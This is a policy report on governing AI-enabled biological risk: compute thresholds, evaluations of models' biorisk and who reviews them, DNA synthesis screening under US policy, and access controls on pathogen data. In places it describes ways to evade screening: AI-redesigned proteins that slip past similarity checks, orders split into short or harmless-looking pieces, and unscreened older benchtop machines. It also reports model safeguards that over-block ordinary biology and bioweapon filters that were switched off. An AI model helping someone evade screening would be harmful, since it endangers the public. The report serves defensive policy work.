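Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the small units into which developers divide its data. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects it. In a genome model such as Evo 2, one token is one base of DNA. A genome model with 40 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens therefore needs about:

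6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

| Rule | Line (operations) | Where the genome model falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | About 22 times above |
| EU AI Act, presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About a fifth of the line |
| 2023 US executive order, other models | 10²⁶ | About 2% of the line |

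The US order required developers of models above its computing thresholds to report safety-test results and security measures to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The genome model would have exceeded the order's separate biological threshold but fallen far below the general one. The biological threshold would also have covered much smaller models, since one with 7 billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. A general-purpose model trained on some biological data would still have been subject to the higher threshold, because its training data was not mainly biological.

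In the EU, the genome model's compute may not matter, because the 10²⁵ presumption applies only to general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's definition, which requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A genome model might qualify. It learns by predicting the next piece of a sequence, much as a chatbot learns from text, and biologists can then use it for several tasks, such as estimating the effect of a mutation or generating new DNA. However, these tasks are all within biology.

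The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 weaken the claim. They suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The genome model meets only the first condition. A pure genome model is therefore most likely outside these rules, although the guidelines are only indicative and the Commission could decide otherwise. The Act also exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research.

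The Act includes biological sequences among the kinds of input and output that the Commission can consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, but this provision covers only models that already count as general-purpose. The White House framework of August 2026 leaves open-weight models out of US federal security review, according to the trade news site Forkast. Evo 2 is open-weight, so a model of this kind could escape review in both places.

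Wang and colleagues object to compute thresholds on more general grounds. Compute is easy to measure but often a poor proxy for harm, because harm depends on how people use a model. They would regulate uses and impacts, and rely on technical proxies sparingly. For example, training the 40-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens of specialised data would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 0.01% of the original compute, but could change the model's abilities considerably.

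This objection is strong against using compute to decide that a model is dangerous, but weaker against using it to decide who must run a test, because a harmless model above the compute threshold can still pass. A reasonable rule would set a low threshold for biological models, require retesting after further training on sensitive data, and base any restrictions on the test results.

### Getting a result that means something

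Developers have relied heavily on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model cards it examined. Benchmarks were also the only tests with reported results that outsiders could clearly interpret, because developers disclosed too little about the others. But beating experts on benchmarks no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. The pre-release GPT-5.5 beat them on all four of SecureBio's question sets.

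Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. On SecureBio's test about high-concern human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. Counting refusals as wrong answers understates a capable model's knowledge, while excluding them bases the score on a few questions that may not be typical. OpenAI had turned off its external content filters for SecureBio, but its model still refused so often on tasks involving biological design tools that the testers could conclude little. They also found parts of the solution in some answers that began as refusals. Testers should measure what a model can do using a version that does not refuse, then separately test the safeguards on the version that people will use.

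A model can also score badly because testers give it too little time or computing power. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 published in 2026, raises this concern about a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50 at the listed price. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and suggest showing how the model's score changes with a larger budget. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the Pro version is the same model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel, and OpenAI evaluates it separately where it thinks the setting could materially affect the risk.

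Testing for CB-2 is also difficult because the most relevant evidence comes from experts judging a model's ideas and advice. According to the Mythos 5.1 reviewers, Anthropic's evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers still agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they thought the same process would be too shallow for a more powerful model. They knew of no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026. More automated tests would make testing faster, but expert judgement is probably unavoidable while the threshold refers to replacing experts.

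### Who checks the developer

SecureBio, an outside tester, had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026. In addition to the automated tests, three biologists with doctorates spent about 22 hours in conversation with the models. This was enough to identify strong scientific reasoning. The testers did not systematically study how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user, and they remained uncertain about it.

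Testing a model is different from reviewing the developer's case that the risk is acceptable, which requires the developer's unpublished results and a chance to question its staff. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers say that, at a minimum, the assessor should receive all the non-public data behind the decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. They take this standard from SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of danger across all its models. They found no sign that anyone had reviewed Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks in this way, although Anthropic had given outsiders a similar version of the model to study other risks.

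A review of this kind can produce findings the developer does not welcome. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material to assess Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Although Anthropic cooperated, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that argument. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differed. Reviewers of biological risk could work the same way, though this review covered automated research rather than pathogens.

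Anthropic's policy does not guarantee comprehensive public review of its risk reports, which the company plans to issue every three to six months. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking such review. A developer that chooses when to invite reviewers can leave them out when it is in a hurry.

Independent review is difficult in such a small field. The notes on Mythos Preview list several automated evaluations that SecureBio developed with Anthropic. SecureBio's staff understand those tests better than almost anyone, but as reviewers they would partly be judging their own work. An agenda could require different organisations to write the tests and review the case. It would then have to include funding to train more reviewers, since few people know enough about both pathogens and AI models.

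### Attaching safeguards to the result

Pannu and colleagues list responses that crossing a threshold could trigger, such as restricting a model to approved users, removing dangerous knowledge after training or submitting the model to a government review of its risks and benefits. Developers should announce these responses before testing, when they do not yet know how the result will affect them. Under a shared instrument, the result would also trigger duties outside the company. If a test showed that new models were better at redesigning sequences to escape screening, DNA suppliers would need to know before the models were released so they could update their checks.

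The safeguards also need testing. SecureBio's BioTIER has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. Testing both groups shows when a developer has achieved a high refusal rate by blocking ordinary biology. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that Fable 5's safeguards at release would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

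Safeguards also have to cover everyone who can reach the model. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a failure that Anthropic had disclosed. A threshold that applies only on the day of public release would have missed this failure. Anthropic later searched the contractors' messages with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

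### Publishing the evidence without publishing the hazard

The AI and biosecurity communities have opposite habits about disclosure. People who want to hold AI companies to account ask them to publish their evaluations, because otherwise the public has only the company's word that a model is safe. Biosecurity specialists usually withhold findings that could help an attacker. A detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could tell a malicious user which model to choose and what to ask it. Some AI companies had already given this reason for not publishing. Pannu and colleagues accepted it as a real problem and proposed a private channel in response.

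Much of the information outsiders need is not hazardous, however. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers based their criticisms on the number of experts, the model's budget and the absence of outside assessors, none of which would help anyone make a weapon. Developers can publish these facts together with the threshold, the type of test and the overall result. They have good reason to withhold the questions, the model's answers and any specific weakness in the safeguards.

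Developers usually compromise by publishing redacted reports. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for example, says the company removed proprietary information and preliminary analysis as well as information that could help threat actors. Readers cannot tell which reason applies to a given redaction. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic removed even the title of one appendix from the table of contents. Developers could fix part of this problem with little effort by labelling each redaction with its reason. A reviewer who has read the full text could then state whether the missing passages would change the conclusion.

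That reviewer would need permission to see sensitive material, through either a government security clearance or a confidentiality agreement. Government bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are natural candidates, although they may also be limited in what they can publish. With any cleared reviewer, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. This is an improvement if the reviewer can publish an unfavourable verdict without the developer's approval. The review is little more than an endorsement if the developer chooses the reviewer and edits the text.

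Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models leaves open what the scientists in its biological case studies intended. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five such cases, from which the company withheld the names of scientists and institutions to avoid endangering legitimate research. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Readers cannot determine whether he is right because Anthropic withheld the details that might settle the question.

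Pannu and colleagues propose a secure private channel through which developers would share their evaluations with one another and with governments. It would let companies compare methods and notice when a rival's test had found something theirs missed. It would not improve public accountability, and every additional member would increase the chance of a leak. Limiting membership to AI developers and governments would also exclude DNA suppliers, who may need a finding most urgently. They could receive a short warning about what to look for without seeing the full evaluation.

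Secrecy also has a political drawback. The anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and fears that the claims will lead to heavy regulation of useful research. People who lose access to a tool because of a test have a fair claim to know how the test worked. Developers should therefore publish by default and give a reason for each omission, and an outside reviewer should decide whether the reason is good enough.

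## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers can change how they screen orders when they learn of a new danger from AI models. This makes screening the leading candidate for a policy tool that addresses AI and biological risks together. Suppliers have screened orders for about twenty years, mostly voluntarily. In November 2026 the US government backed screening with penalties, but only for federally funded research.

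### How a supplier checks an order

A supplier first finds out who is buying. In 2009 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry body, adopted a protocol under which customers give their institution, shipping address and contact details, and the supplier checks their names against national databases. US federal guidance built on this in 2010 by telling suppliers to look for signs of an unsuitable user, use or destination, and by letting people without an institution give references instead (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

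Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms and toxins. The 2010 guidance recommended that suppliers check the proteins that the DNA could produce as well as the DNA itself, because different stretches of DNA can produce the same protein. Cells read DNA three bases at a time, and a reading can start at any of three positions on either strand, so suppliers have six possible translations to check. The software flagged an order if its closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin and no unregulated organism matched equally well. This "best match" rule saved suppliers from investigating every gene that a dangerous bacterium shares with its harmless relatives.

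Even accurate software raises many false alarms when dangerous orders are rare. In a hypothetical batch of 100,000 orders, suppose ten should worry the supplier, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to resolve about 1,009 flags to find those nine orders. Human review was already expensive in 2009, when falling DNA prices were leaving suppliers less revenue to pay for it.

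An expert reviews each flagged order and accepts it, refuses it or asks the customer for more information. The customer may well be a vaccine laboratory with a good reason to want the sequence. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the 2024 federal framework also let suppliers exempt sequences that met the definition of a sequence of concern but posed no known risk of disease or toxicity.

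If the supplier still has doubts, it reports the order to the authorities, in practice usually the FBI. Without a report, a customer refused by one company can try another. Suppliers have found reporting difficult because customers expect confidentiality and an order can reveal valuable intellectual property. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, addresses part of this problem by encrypting both the order and the database before comparing them. This keeps customers' orders confidential and prevents anyone from extracting a list of dangerous sequences from the database.

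Finally, the supplier keeps records of the order and the checks, usually for eight years because prosecutors have that long to bring a case under the federal law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful justification.

### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

Epstein and colleagues trace the demand for screening to 2002, when scientists in New York State used synthetic DNA and a published sequence to make poliovirus without starting from live virus. Some companies were already checking orders or soon began to. In 2004 George Church, a Harvard biologist, proposed that every supplier check orders. He also wanted licences for synthesis machines and their reagents, and a clearing house that would look for related orders placed with different companies.

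Two years later a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. That summer seven suppliers formed a consortium, partly to get sensible regulation before anything went wrong. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and suggested that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and didn't require a new regulator.

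Competition put pressure on the voluntary system in 2009, when two of the largest suppliers proposed a fully automated check against a preselected list. This would have been faster and cheaper than human review but less thorough, and they withdrew the plan within months after criticism. The consortium's protocol and the 2010 guidance then set out broadly similar checks. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that voluntary compliance was widespread but suggested that a funding condition would strengthen suppliers' incentive to comply.

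Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains why in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing one, and a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Gammack's company would benefit if its competitors had to screen too, but his account of their incentives could still be right.

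The government adopted the funding condition in April 2024, more than seventeen years after the advisory board suggested it, in a framework that grew out of the 2023 executive order on AI. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of the government's framework. From April 2025, suppliers were to look for concerning stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. From 13 October 2026, they were to look for stretches of 50 nucleotides, and also for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity but do not come from a listed agent.

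In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised or replacement framework within 90 days. The replacement took eighteen months, which left suppliers preparing for the second stage of a framework that the government intended to abandon. Eleven days before the October deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that officials had still not issued the promised guidance meant to make the new standard workable.

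| Federal rule | Whom it binds | What suppliers check | Who checks the suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody | Double-stranded DNA, for stretches of 200 base pairs | Nobody |
| 2024 framework | Buyers with federal life-science funding | DNA and RNA, for stretches of 200 nucleotides, then 50 | Mainly the suppliers themselves, by declaring that they comply |
| 2026 policy | Buyers with federal life-science funding | DNA and RNA orders of 50 nucleotides or more | NIST tests the screening; the health department lists approved suppliers |

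### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from an "Adherent Supplier". CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains how the government will decide which suppliers qualify. NIST sets the standards and verifies the screeners, the services that examine sequences. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, publishes the list of suppliers.

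Once the policy is fully in force, a university laboratory ordering a gene with a federal grant must choose a supplier from the list. The supplier verifies the laboratory's identity and sends the sequence to a NIST-verified screener. If the screener flags the order, it notifies federal authorities such as the FBI directly, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. The supplier keeps the screening records and its exchanges with the customer for at least eight years.

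The policy applies the same idea to benchtop machines, which print DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, and the new policy also covers their use. A machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and it may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified. Otherwise a buyer could pass one identity check and then print anything.

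NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will try to get test orders past screeners and suppliers. This is a considerable improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied mainly on suppliers' declarations. Two suppliers could both declare that they screened while using software of very different quality, and a buyer had little way of knowing which screened better.

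A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases that laboratories used to make on their own. The duties phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

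The public list tells honest buyers where to shop, but dishonest buyers can also use it to see which companies are missing. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects. One goal is that a malicious customer should not easily be able to identify a supplier that would let an order through. A list of approved suppliers works against this goal as long as unapproved ones can sell to private buyers.

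### Buyers without federal money

The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That figure covers legitimate research, so it is little help in judging who might misuse DNA. Someone planning harm does not need a federal grant, so the policy probably does not cover the people it is most important to stop.

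The policy may still reach some private firms indirectly, because a supplier that sells to both universities and private firms may find it simpler to screen every order than to run two systems. The policy's text encourages this, but NTI notes that nothing requires it and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. A few such suppliers would be enough to undermine the policy if customers who intend harm could find them.

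Congress could close the gap by regulating the sale instead of the buyer's funding. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. It would direct the Department of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the requirement would apply to every supplier selling to US customers, and that audits and adversarial tests would be used to check compliance.

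The Senate bill also covers more than DNA synthesis. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, NIST would run a "sandbox" for trying out biosecurity tools and more flexible rules. The government would review its existing biosecurity powers, plan how to fill the gaps and begin carrying out that plan within current law. The bill's breadth could help a joint agenda, because the review might find duties that no agency now performs, but it also gives more committees and agencies a reason to object.

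The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. It is probably the bill from August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, that ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes as narrower than the Senate's. A narrower bill may be easier to pass and would still be worth having if it covered private sales.

NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills. Its version would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, including their sales abroad. Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, while NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences. The sponsors had not reconciled their bills by 12 November 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will probably have to introduce a combined bill in the next Congress, as NTI's timetable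 assumes.

California might act sooner. Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864 on 11 February 2026, which would require similar screening within the state, though neither Mehta and Hopkins nor Gammack reports that it has become law. California already has a 2022 statute on gene synthesis providers that concerns its public universities. Gammack welcomes the state's effort but warns that different rules in each state would be hard to administer, and that buyers could easily avoid them by ordering elsewhere. A state law is therefore most useful if it copies the federal standards and extends them to private buyers, so that suppliers need only one screening system.

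The main economic objection to a universal duty to screen is that large suppliers can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and might welcome a rule that drives out competitors. To address this risk, Mehta and Hopkins recommend public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of building it. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that several screening tools are already free. Suppliers must still pay staff to resolve flags, though, and this cost is harder to absorb for a company with few orders.

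### Why AI companies support a rule for DNA suppliers

On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories want legislators to require screening for both synthesis orders and synthesis equipment. The letter says they include "builders of AI and biotechnology" who disagree about AI policy more generally. ChinaTalk names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the letter's supporters.

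The letter's argument for screening does not depend on AI. Scientists have published methods for reconstructing viruses from DNA for more than two decades, so a supplier is well placed to stop misuse whatever tools the customer has. AI companies have further reasons to support screening, because their own filters sometimes fail and they cannot control what people do with a competitor's model or an open-weight one. Screening can catch a dangerous order in any of these cases.

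Screening also places little burden on AI companies. ChinaTalk counts this among screening's political advantages, since synthesis providers do the work and AI development hardly slows. A less charitable reading of the companies' support is that they want the public to see DNA synthesis as the place to stop biological misuse, because this weakens the argument for restricting models. The letter does not reveal its signatories' motives. Their support strongly suggests that they consider screening worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that screening can replace safeguards on models.

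Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation to require screening across the whole market, and Mehta and Hopkins name Twist and Ginkgo among the firms that backed earlier bills. A supplier that already screens gains from a rule that makes its competitors do the same. The AI companies and the suppliers want the same law for different reasons, which makes it easier to pass but leaves neither group with much reason to ask for duties on AI developers.

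The duties that NTI and CITI Program describe in NSTM-6 fall on suppliers, screeners and federally funded buyers. None of these duties requires an AI developer to warn NIST or the screeners about a new model that is much better at redesigning proteins. Under the policy, screeners therefore still depend on AI developers for this information, and that dependence justifies a joint rule.

The missing duty could be as small as requiring developers to privately give NIST any test results that bear on screening, early enough for screeners to update their software before the model's release. NIST is a convenient recipient because it already houses CAISI, which works on AI standards and testing. If investigators found that the customer behind a suspicious order had used a particular AI model, they could also tell its developer, who might then find similar accounts. Monrad and colleagues are looking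 for ways to relay signs of misuse from across the biological supply chain to law enforcement, and their work could support such an exchange.

With these duties, screening would be a shared instrument. Without them it is a biotechnology rule that AI companies support.

### Screening by resemblance and by function

Similarity-based screening relies on related organisms having similar sequences. If an ordered sequence closely resembles part of a known pathogen's genome, it probably came from that pathogen or a relative, and the software can flag it even if its function is unknown. This works well against someone who copies a published genome.

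Screening works less well against redesigned sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and much of what it does depends on the shape it folds into. Quite different chains can fold into similar shapes. AI design tools can search for these alternatives, which helps drug developers find more stable versions of a protein. The same tools could produce a version of a harmful protein whose sequence is too different from the original for screening software to detect. Gammack adds that AI might help someone divide a worrying design into parts that each look harmless.

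The best-known test of this weakness appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past suppliers' screening software in computer-based tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, so the study does not establish a working method of attack. Screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared. This is encouraging evidence that they can adapt when researchers warn them first, but it does not show how they would cope with an undisclosed method.

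Newer AI systems have increased the concern. Monrad and colleagues, writing for a funder that has long championed screening, say the abilities of AI agents may leave many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. They cite SecureBio's pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They remain optimistic about better algorithms, but they accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped and say they would then give it lower priority.

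Screening by function would check what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles. The second stage of the 2024 framework moved in this direction, which Ram describes as a shift from resemblance to function. A functional screen could catch a redesigned toxin that no longer looked like the original. It could also be quicker to clear orders for harmless genes that come from dangerous organisms, which would reduce false alarms.

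Predicting what a sequence does is much harder than measuring how similar it is to another. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that nobody could then predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, argued the same year that a database of dangerous sequences would take considerable resources and probably lag behind the science. Biological AI models have improved prediction since then, so although they make screening harder, they may also help to improve it. They still make mistakes, and a screening mistake either lets a dangerous order through or delays a legitimate one.

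Functional screening also leaves suppliers less certain that they have complied. It is much harder for a company to show that it could not have been expected to foresee what an unfamiliar sequence would do than to show that it compared an order with every entry on an official list. This is why suppliers wanted official guidance before October 2026. NSTM-6 could ease this problem, because NIST will maintain both the list and the algorithm, and a supplier can rely on a verified screener. How far the new system will screen by function depends on the standards NIST writes.

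A good functional screen would be dual-use, because a program that reliably recognised dangerous designs could also help its user make them. NIST will therefore have to decide who can run the strongest screening programs without supervision. Screening will probably require both methods for some time, with similarity checks used for the large majority of orders and functional prediction only for unfamiliar sequences or suspicious combinations.

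### Short orders, old machines, other routes and money

Critics of NSTM-6 mostly want it to do more. Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"), relays reactions that *Science* gathered from Kevin Esvelt of MIT, Gronvall, and Drew Endy of Stanford. All three see value in the policy, and Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

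Esvelt's main concern is the limit of 50 nucleotides. Someone could buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them later, and no supplier would see the whole sequence. The government has heard versions of this objection since 2010, when it left short pieces out of its guidance because they were harder to turn into a pathogen and harder to screen. The new limit falls within the range of 40 to 50 base pairs that most respondents to a federal consultation favoured in 2020. Methods for assembling short pieces have since improved, and Monrad and colleagues now consider gene-length screening insufficient on its own.

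Lowering the limit further would help only partly, because a very short sequence may occur in many harmless organisms and cause many false alarms. Screening several orders together would be more useful. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have required suppliers to detect short sequences that a customer could assemble into something dangerous. A screener that works for many suppliers could search for related orders across all of them, much as Church's clearing house would have done. Customers would have to accept that somebody could link their purchases, though encryption like SecureDNA's might make them more willing.

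Gronvall objects that the policy's rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Laboratories already own many older machines that will synthesize whatever DNA their users request. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. The problem should shrink as old machines wear out, though nobody knows how quickly. Regulators could address machines already in use sooner by controlling the reagents they need. In 2004, Church proposed licensing both the reagents and the instruments. Monrad and colleagues believe that nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines, which suggests that easy improvements may have gone unnoticed.

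Gronvall also points out that people can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy applies only in the United States. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, count more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, and outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Gronvall concludes that screening is necessary but one measure among many, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

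Screening is still useful, although these other routes limit what it can achieve. Someone who has to modify an existing organism must first obtain it, and US law already controls who may possess the most dangerous ones. They also need laboratory skills that might matter less if they could order the gene. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on some of the remaining routes, including contract research companies, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens and plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes.

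Endy's objection concerns NIST, which must write standards, verify screeners, maintain the list of sequences and run adversarial tests within a short period. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". The health department, which must maintain the list of suppliers, has also lost staff and money, and Mehta and Hopkins report that this has already stalled some of its biosecurity work. Esvelt also expects a heavy workload for biosafety officers at research institutions.

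Congress could answer the objection by funding NIST's work in the same law that extends screening to private buyers. Until it does, the timetable is the policy's weakest point. If NIST has verified only a few screeners by October 2027, federally funded laboratories will have few suppliers, and officials may have to choose between delaying the rule and holding up legitimate research.

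## Controlling access to biological AI models and pathogen data

A DNA supplier can act only once somebody has a design to order, but the people who hold pathogen data and develop biological AI models can act earlier by deciding who gets to use the data and models. They can leave sensitive data out of training, restrict access to the data, give some users more access to a model than others, or release everything openly. They can reconsider any of these choices later except open release.

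### The field to be governed

The most detailed survey of the field is the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in September 2025. Chan and colleagues give a figure of 1,107 tools in 76 countries, which is close to the index's. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of RAND Europe slides, gives 1,131 tools in the same number of countries. The tools range from software that designs viral vectors, which carry genes into cells for therapy, to programs that plan experiments.

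RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored 57 of the most advanced tools, from 24 countries, on their potential for misuse and on how mature and available they were. It rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", warranting case-by-case follow-up. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the Red tools are open source. The more precise figure in circulation, 61.5%, corresponds to eight of the 13.

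These percentages come from a small sample of unusually capable tools, so they do not mean that a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The sample also goes out of date quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared within the previous 18 months. RAND is therefore building a continuously updated version, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for trusted governments. This version will include a calculator for developers to estimate their own tool's risk, though RAND does not intend the result as a safety certificate.

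Many biological AI tools need only modest computing power and open datasets, as Zakaria points out, so export controls on hardware may not constrain their developers. Good pathogen data is harder to get than computing power, which makes controlling access to it an attractive option.

### Leaving data out and restricting who gets it

The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, removed viral data before training, as Evo 2's developers did, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. A developer can take this step without anyone's permission and still publish the model. However, it removes some abilities that are useful to vaccine researchers, and it does not bind other developers. Leaving data out of training has also proved insufficient on its own.

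Restricting the data would affect every developer who needs it. The restrictions can work only while models depend on the right data, which they still appear to do. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological tools will keep learning from large datasets. In spring 2026, NTI found that large biological models still had difficulty predicting the effects of viral mutations and did poorly on cases unlike their training data.

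More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues), published in *Science* in February 2026, argues for restricting a narrow band of data and leaving nearly all the rest open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, describes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name resembles that of the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond.

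| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most of biology | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Properties of viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Accredited identity |
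| BDL-3 | Properties of viruses from families likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families with human pandemic potential more dangerous than known natural strains | Pre-screening and the closest monitoring |

A dataset's level therefore depends on what an AI system could learn from it, not on a list of named pathogens. The higher levels mostly cover functional data, which links a virus's genes to what the virus does. A new genome sequence from a human virus would normally fall under BDL-1. If a laboratory also measured how changes to that genome affected the virus's ability to spread, the combined dataset would move to BDL-3 or BDL-4.

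For these upper levels, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments, secure computer systems that hold the data. Researchers would send their code to the system, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The operator would approve users and their institutions, and would not let anyone take away the weights of a model trained there on highly hazardous data. OpenSAFELY, which holds health records in England, works in roughly this way. Nobody has shown that such systems can handle very large AI training runs. The computing would also be expensive, so the group wants Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories can use for a fee.

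A scientist would classify a project before collecting data, ideally with a simple official tool. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to be independent because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the research it oversees.

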